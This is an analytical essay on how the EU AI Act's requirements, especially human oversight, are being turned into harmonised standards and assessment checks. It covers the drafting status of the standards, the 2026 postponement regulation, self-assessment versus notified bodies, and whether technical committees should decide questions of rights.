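Robustness was the best-documented principle, with evidence in 57.6% of the 519 summaries. Fairness appeared in 25%, traceability in 8.3% and explainability in 3.5%. The six principles don't include human oversight. The closest is usability, which includes testing how clinicians work with the device. Evidence for usability fell from 36.2% of summaries in 2021 to 16.2% in 2025, while evidence for fairness rose from 12.8% to 33.5%. The usability evidence was often just a reference to a general engineering standard, with nothing on whether doctors trust the device too much.

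A missing sentence in a summary doesn't prove that the device lacks a safeguard. Salih and colleagues acknowledge that the manufacturer may have the evidence and not have published it. If no manufacturer reports a safeguard that it doesn't have, then

share of summaries with evidence = share of devices with the safeguard × share of those whose makers report it

For traceability, the left-hand side is 8.3%. This could equally mean that 83% of the devices have good records and 10% of their makers mention them, or that 10% have good records and 83% of their makers mention them. The first case calls for better summaries, whereas the second calls for better devices. Telling them apart would require comparing a sample of summaries with the manufacturers' internal files.

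The figures still show a problem for a hospital that relies on the summaries to choose a device, because it can't use evidence they leave out. A positive score also doesn't mean the evidence was good enough, since the researchers recorded what kind of evidence each summary contained but didn't judge its quality.

### Technical detail, time and authority

Suppose a company makes software that detects strokes on brain scans, and one of its developers suspects that it misses more strokes in women. An inventory of tools would list the fairness toolkit she needs, whether or not she had heard of it. An interviewer would learn that she had tested for the problem only if she remembered doing so and was willing to talk about it. The public summary would include the result only if the company chose to report it. The inventory could therefore be full and the developer confident in her interview while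 the summary omitted the result, and none of the three would show whether the software went on to miss fewer strokes.

The evidence suggests that a lack of time and incentives limits work on fairness more than a shortage of methods does. Developers have many toolkits, but teams still leave known problems unfixed because a fix would delay the product or make it less accurate. More detail would help some teams choose a suitable metric, but it wouldn't give them more time before launch.

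The example of privacy suggests that a stronger incentive can make practitioners more aware of a principle. Privacy consistently ranked first in the four surveys of practitioners' priorities that Deng and colleagues found, and many European practitioners attributed their awareness of it to data protection law. However, a 2023 study in the same review found that practitioners often lacked a basic understanding of differential privacy, the technique that the trustworthy AI surveys explain in most detail. Companies may therefore need staff with the relevant skills as well as an incentive to act.

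For oversight, developers probably lack detailed guidance as well as time. They have no standard measure of a supervisor's performance to build towards, and the inventories offer little help with this. They also lack authority. With another month, the stroke software's developer could make it record a doctor's own judgement before showing its answer, but she couldn't decide how many doctors the hospital has on duty at night or whether they have time to look at the scan properly.

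General guidance seems unlikely to make up for any of this, since the computing code of ethics that Mittelstadt discusses had little effect on engineers' decisions. That result is a reason to doubt the value of another list of principles, but it provides little evidence about detailed tests, because a code is much less specific than an engineering specification.

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations better than more interviews. A large company could give forty teams the same prototype, with a planted flaw that makes its stop control fail under heavy load. Ten teams would get a precise specification for the control, ten an extra week and the power to postpone the release, ten both, and ten neither. If the specification alone led most teams to find and fix the flaw, technical detail would be the main thing developers lacked. If it helped only the teams that could also postpone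 the release, better surveys would do little good until managers gave developers that power.

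## Tests and standards written for the EU AI Act

The precise specification in that experiment could come from a European standard. The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, and the European Commission has asked standards bodies for the technical detail. By late October 2026 they had published only one of the main standards, which covers quality management. One group of researchers listed checks for every requirement without waiting for the remaining standards. These checks include tests for robustness but none for human oversight.

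### How a harmonised standard works

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards written by standards bodies. For AI, the Commission turned to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies with 34 national members. They had set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021.

The Commission first requested standards in May 2023, before lawmakers had adopted the Act, and replaced that request with a revised one in June 2025. The request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, including the one on human oversight, so the EU has formally asked for the detail that the technical surveys lack. The request does not cover Article 27, on rights impact assessments.

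Experts on the committee write a draft, and CEN and CENELEC send it to their national members and other interested parties for comment, a stage called the enquiry. The members then normally hold a formal vote. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the European Commission checks whether it reflects the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

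Suppose a harmonised standard required that an operator be able to stop a benefits system within ten seconds, and described how to time this. A provider whose system passed could show the result to an authority. If the authority thought ten seconds was too slow, it would have to overcome the presumption that the system complies. Providers don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but if they don't, they need another way to show that people can oversee their system effectively.

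In February 2026, the European Commission described its role in this in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work as observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but says it cannot interfere with the technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

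### Where the standards stood in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC missed a first deadline of April 2025 and a second of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. In October 2025 they agreed that if the enquiry on a draft goes well, they can publish it without a formal vote, and the committee will deal with any comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC (2025) call this measure exceptional and temporary. A hospital association could still point out a serious gap in the oversight standard and have to wait until the second edition for a fix.

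The table below combines a July 2026 list published in Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), with later information on individual standards. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry began in May 2026 |
| Data and bias | prEN 18284 (datasets); prEN 18283 (bias) | In development |
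| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry began in May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | No general standard listed; prEN 18281 covers accuracy in computer vision | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |

The members' vote on the quality management standard closed on 11 June 2026, so CEN and CENELEC apparently did not use the shortcut for it. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its entry into force to 14 October. A published standard creates the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed it and it has been cited in the Official Journal. At the time of the vote, the online catalogue iTeh Standards still marked the quality management standard as "Not Harmonized"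 under the AI Act.

The quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, so a provider could follow it fully and still not know how many errors a supervisor should catch. CEN and CENELEC also published a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists before one on how people should oversee AI systems.

The international standards bodies are no further ahead on oversight. The Luxembourg list includes a published ISO/IEC series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, while ISO/IEC guidance on human oversight is still in development. This is much the same gap as in the technical surveys, and many of the people who write standards presumably draw on the same research.

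The draft on risk management is the best indication so far of how much detail to expect. According to DIN, the German standards body, the draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for which risks are acceptable "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies could therefore follow the draft and still set very different limits. If each sells triage software to a hospital that sees 50,000 emergency patients a year, one might accept misjudging 1 urgent case per 1,000 patients and the other 1 per 100. The first company's hospital could then expect 50 such mistakes a year and the second's 500.

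The draft would still help an auditor, who could check whether a company meets the number it has written down, such as "1 per 1,000". A hospital could also compare the two numbers before it buys. But the vendor decides what counts as acceptable, as it did under the Commission's original proposal for the Act.

CEN and CENELEC sent their members the draft, titled *AI Risk Management* (2026). Germany held a public enquiry on it from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), so the text may change. The logging standard, which is in the same series as the one on human oversight, should have reached the enquiry stage by 12 February 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, but got there more than 15 months late. If CEN and CENELEC publish it in May 2027 as planned, about six months will remain for the Commission to review it and companies to apply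 it before the first duties for high-risk systems begin.

### From legal requirements to checks

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) used the guidelines' seven requirements as headings and added four for duties that the Act places on companies: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They divided each heading into smaller requirements, then searched existing standards, an auditors' manual, data protection law and other guidance for ways to check each one. Where those sources gave too little technical detail, they turned to the scientific literature.

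The result is a list of 66 methods, each labelled by type and target. The type is a control, which is a procedure or safeguard an organisation has in place, or a test, which measures how something behaves. The target can be the data, the model, the organisation's processes, the final product, or a combination of these.

| Requirement | Controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 7 | 0 |
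| Technical robustness and safety | 2 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 8 | 1 |
| Transparency | 6 | 2 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 3 | 2 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 1 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 |
| The four added headings together | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 13 |

Robustness is the only requirement with more tests than controls. Accountability, which includes redress, has no tests. None of the seven methods for human oversight targets the data or the model, which fits the earlier explanation that oversight depends on the deployment.

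One method from each of the two requirements shows the difference.

| | Human agency and oversight | Technical robustness and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller requirement | Human in the loop | Accuracy and uncertainty |
| Method | Manual override | Model calibration |
| What the assessor checks | Whether a person can take control at any time while the system is running | Whether the model's confidence scores match its performance |
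| Type | Control | Test |
| Target | Processes; final product | Model |

Calibration is easy to measure. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 scans, half with 90% confidence and half with 60%. If it gets 410 of the first 500 right and 290 of the second 500, its accuracy is 82% and 58%. Its confidence is off by 8 points in the first group and 2 in the second, an average of 5. Anyone with the same data would get the same result, but Buscemi and colleagues don't say whether an average error of 5 points is good enough.

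A manual override can be tested. An assessor could just look for the button and read the manual, but could also have operators take control at 200 random moments, some of them while the system is under heavy load. If all 200 attempts worked, the assessor could be 95% confident that the override fails less than about 1.5% of the time. So the label reflects how Buscemi and colleagues describe the check more than any limit on what an engineer could measure.

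Some of their tests are also weaker than the name suggests. For stress testing, the assessor checks whether the system has faced extreme loads, and for red teaming, whether anyone has tried to attack it. Read literally, the first check is satisfied even if the system failed its stress test badly, because somebody ran the test. For drift detection (noticing that incoming data no longer resemble the training data), the assessor confirms that the organisation has a way to monitor this and evaluate its effects, which is close to the definition of a control. Counting five tests for robustness and none for oversight therefore overstates the difference between them. The real advantage of robustness is that engineers already have stress tests and attack methods for an assessor to ask about.

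The seven methods for oversight also cover less of it than a reader might expect from their number. Three concern users' consent, their preferences and their ability to switch AI functions on or off. In another, supervisory control, the assessor judges whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, which more or less repeats the legal requirement. None deals with automation bias, although Article 14 mentions it by name.

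Human rights get even less coverage. The main entry is a control under societal and environmental well-being that requires the assessor to judge whether the system's design aligns with fundamental rights, but it doesn't explain how. For redress, the assessor checks whether "users" can report problems or contest outcomes. In the housing benefit example, the city is the software's user, so the woman who lost her payments might not count as one.

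Buscemi and colleagues are applying their list to a system at the Swedish vehicle maker Scania that monitors a vehicle's internal network for signs of a cyberattack. For the manual override item, they record that engineers and operators can override the system's decisions. However, an attack on a moving vehicle might be over before an engineer saw the alert. A test would measure how long the engineer took to respond and how often the correction was right.

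The team describes the list as a reusable reference that is neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and it gives auditors a good place to start. An auditor could improve it a great deal by recording how the system performed on each check as well as whether the provider tested it.

### The 2026 postponement

Delays to the standards also led lawmakers to change the law. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they explain that late standards, and delays to the national authorities that will enforce the Act, made compliance more of a burden than expected. They concluded that the original starting date was no longer justified given the costs. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July.

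For the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The postponement covers the requirements for human oversight as well as the technical ones. Both dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if CEN and CENELEC are late again. Providers would then have to comply without a presumption of conformity. According to the preamble, the Commission should make sure that standards or other guidance are ready in time.

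The delay will also let some systems avoid the duties for much longer. A high-risk system that is on the market before the starting date comes under the new rules only if its design later changes significantly, and every system launched during the extra sixteen months can benefit from this exemption. Suppose two companies make similar recruitment software, and one sells its first copy on 1 December 2027 and the other on 3 December. The second company must meet all the requirements, but the first can keep selling the same model to private employers without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

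Software companies usually change their products before long, so many will lose the exemption. Until then, the first company has a reason to avoid significant changes, including ones that would help people oversee the system. For example, it might lose the exemption if it added a screen for recruiters to record their own judgement first.

The regulation also relaxed the Act's requirement that providers and deployers ensure their staff understand AI well enough. They must now take measures to help staff develop that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. This makes the duty harder to test, which is a pity because a test of staff knowledge is one of the few oversight-related measures that an organisation can easily run. The separate duty to give oversight to competent, trained people may partly make up for this.

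On fairness, by contrast, lawmakers widened the Act's permission to process sensitive data in order to correct bias. The permission originally covered providers of high-risk systems, and now also covers deployers of those systems and providers and deployers of other AI, on similar conditions. A hospital that suspects that its triage software misjudges patients from one ethnic group may therefore be able to check for itself.

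Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She objects that the Act regulates too much and requires too much of high-risk systems. Calling the changes cosmetic is a little harsh on the regulation as a whole, since the changes to staff training and sensitive data have real effects, but it is fairer on the standards. More time will help if the committee was simply short of it, but not if the members can't agree on a threshold or nobody has the data to set one. For oversight, disagreement or missing data seems at least as likely a problem as lack of time.

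### Who checks that a system complies

The Act has two procedures for applying a standard. In one, providers check their own systems, and in the other, an outside organisation called a notified body checks them. According to the preamble to the 2026 regulation, biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or emotions, are the only high-risk uses listed in the Act that notified bodies currently cover. A company that sells software for screening job applicants or scoring borrowers will therefore assess its own product.

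AI in regulated products is more often checked by an outside body, but not always. Some product laws let a manufacturer follow harmonised standards instead of using a notified body, and the 2026 regulation confirms that adding high-risk AI to the product does not remove that choice. The content of the standard matters most in these cases, because no independent assessor will notice what it leaves out.

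The trials of ALTAI are a good argument for more independent certification, because they showed how easily an organisation can give itself plausible answers. A bank's staff are unlikely to judge their own complaints procedure as strictly as an independent assessor would. The assessor could ask for the complaint records, or plant errors among the cases that supervisors review.

Certification alone would not solve the problem, however. Laux and colleagues pointed out that a company that chooses and pays its assessor can look for a lenient one. An assessor can also only be as strict as the available checks allow. If 53 of the 66 methods listed by Buscemi and colleagues are controls, a certificate based on that list would mostly confirm that the right procedures and documents exist. Buyers might take the certificate as evidence that the system works well and supervise it less carefully. For oversight,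 it would make sense to agree on a few tests first and then require outsiders to run them.

The EU may also have too few assessors at first. Notified bodies that already check products under other EU laws can, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin. In the meantime, they can apply for full designation under the AI Act, and the supply of assessors will depend on how many do.

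### Whether technical committees should decide

The case for standards is that a requirement protects people only if someone can check whether it has been met. Until someone defines "effective oversight", a company can use any definition its lawyers can defend. Standards can also save each company from inventing its own tests, and they let buyers compare products on the same measure.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards. It wants the standards committee to publish its minutes and working documents, the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, and consultants to disclose their clients. When the group asked the Commission for the affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. The affiliations should be published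 because outsiders can't easily check the claim about large companies without them.

When the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into the complaint, she questioned the Commission's reply to the complainant that data protection and copyright prevented it from widely sharing the minutes of the meetings that produce harmonised standards. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that these standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in seeing finished harmonised standards, but it didn't decide whether this extends to the minutes. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency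 around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission replies that it checks every standard before citing it, and that CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have involved small companies and civil society. But being involved can bring little influence. At a seminar held by CEN and CENELEC (2026), the European Trade Union Confederation described its right to give an opinion on standards as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". Only the national members can vote, and the confederation doesn't have enough experts to send one to each of the 34 members.

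Publishing the minutes would take little effort and would answer some of these complaints, but it wouldn't settle whether even a balanced committee should decide questions of rights. Engineers are qualified to decide how to time a stop button or count a supervisor's mistakes, but they have no special authority to decide how many people a city may wrongly refuse housing benefit. The same objection applies to fairness, where someone has to choose between measures that can't all be satisfied at once.

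But so far, the draft on risk management leaves each provider to decide what risk is acceptable, rather than imposing the committee's view on everyone. This suggests that critics may be worrying about the wrong outcome, since a provider has less legitimacy than a committee to make that decision and a greater stake in it. Keeping questions of rights away from technical committees will protect people only if someone with more legitimacy decides them.

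The Commission could do so through "common specifications", detailed rules that it writes itself, and the Ombudsman has asked whether the Commission would use them to replace a deficient standard. Lawmakers could also write more of the detail into the Act. The 2026 regulation shows that they can be precise. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and its preamble explains which parts of the body count and why cartoons don't.

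Some details of human oversight may be better left to negotiation between employers and unions than set by a standard or a law. A limit on how many cases a supervisor has to review in a shift would be one of the most useful requirements, since tired people miss more errors, but it is also a working condition. The trade union confederation cited workforce allocation and performance management as examples of the limits of standardisation, because employers and unions negotiate such matters. A standard could describe how to measure a supervisor's error rate at different workloads, and the two sides could then use the results to negotiate the limit.
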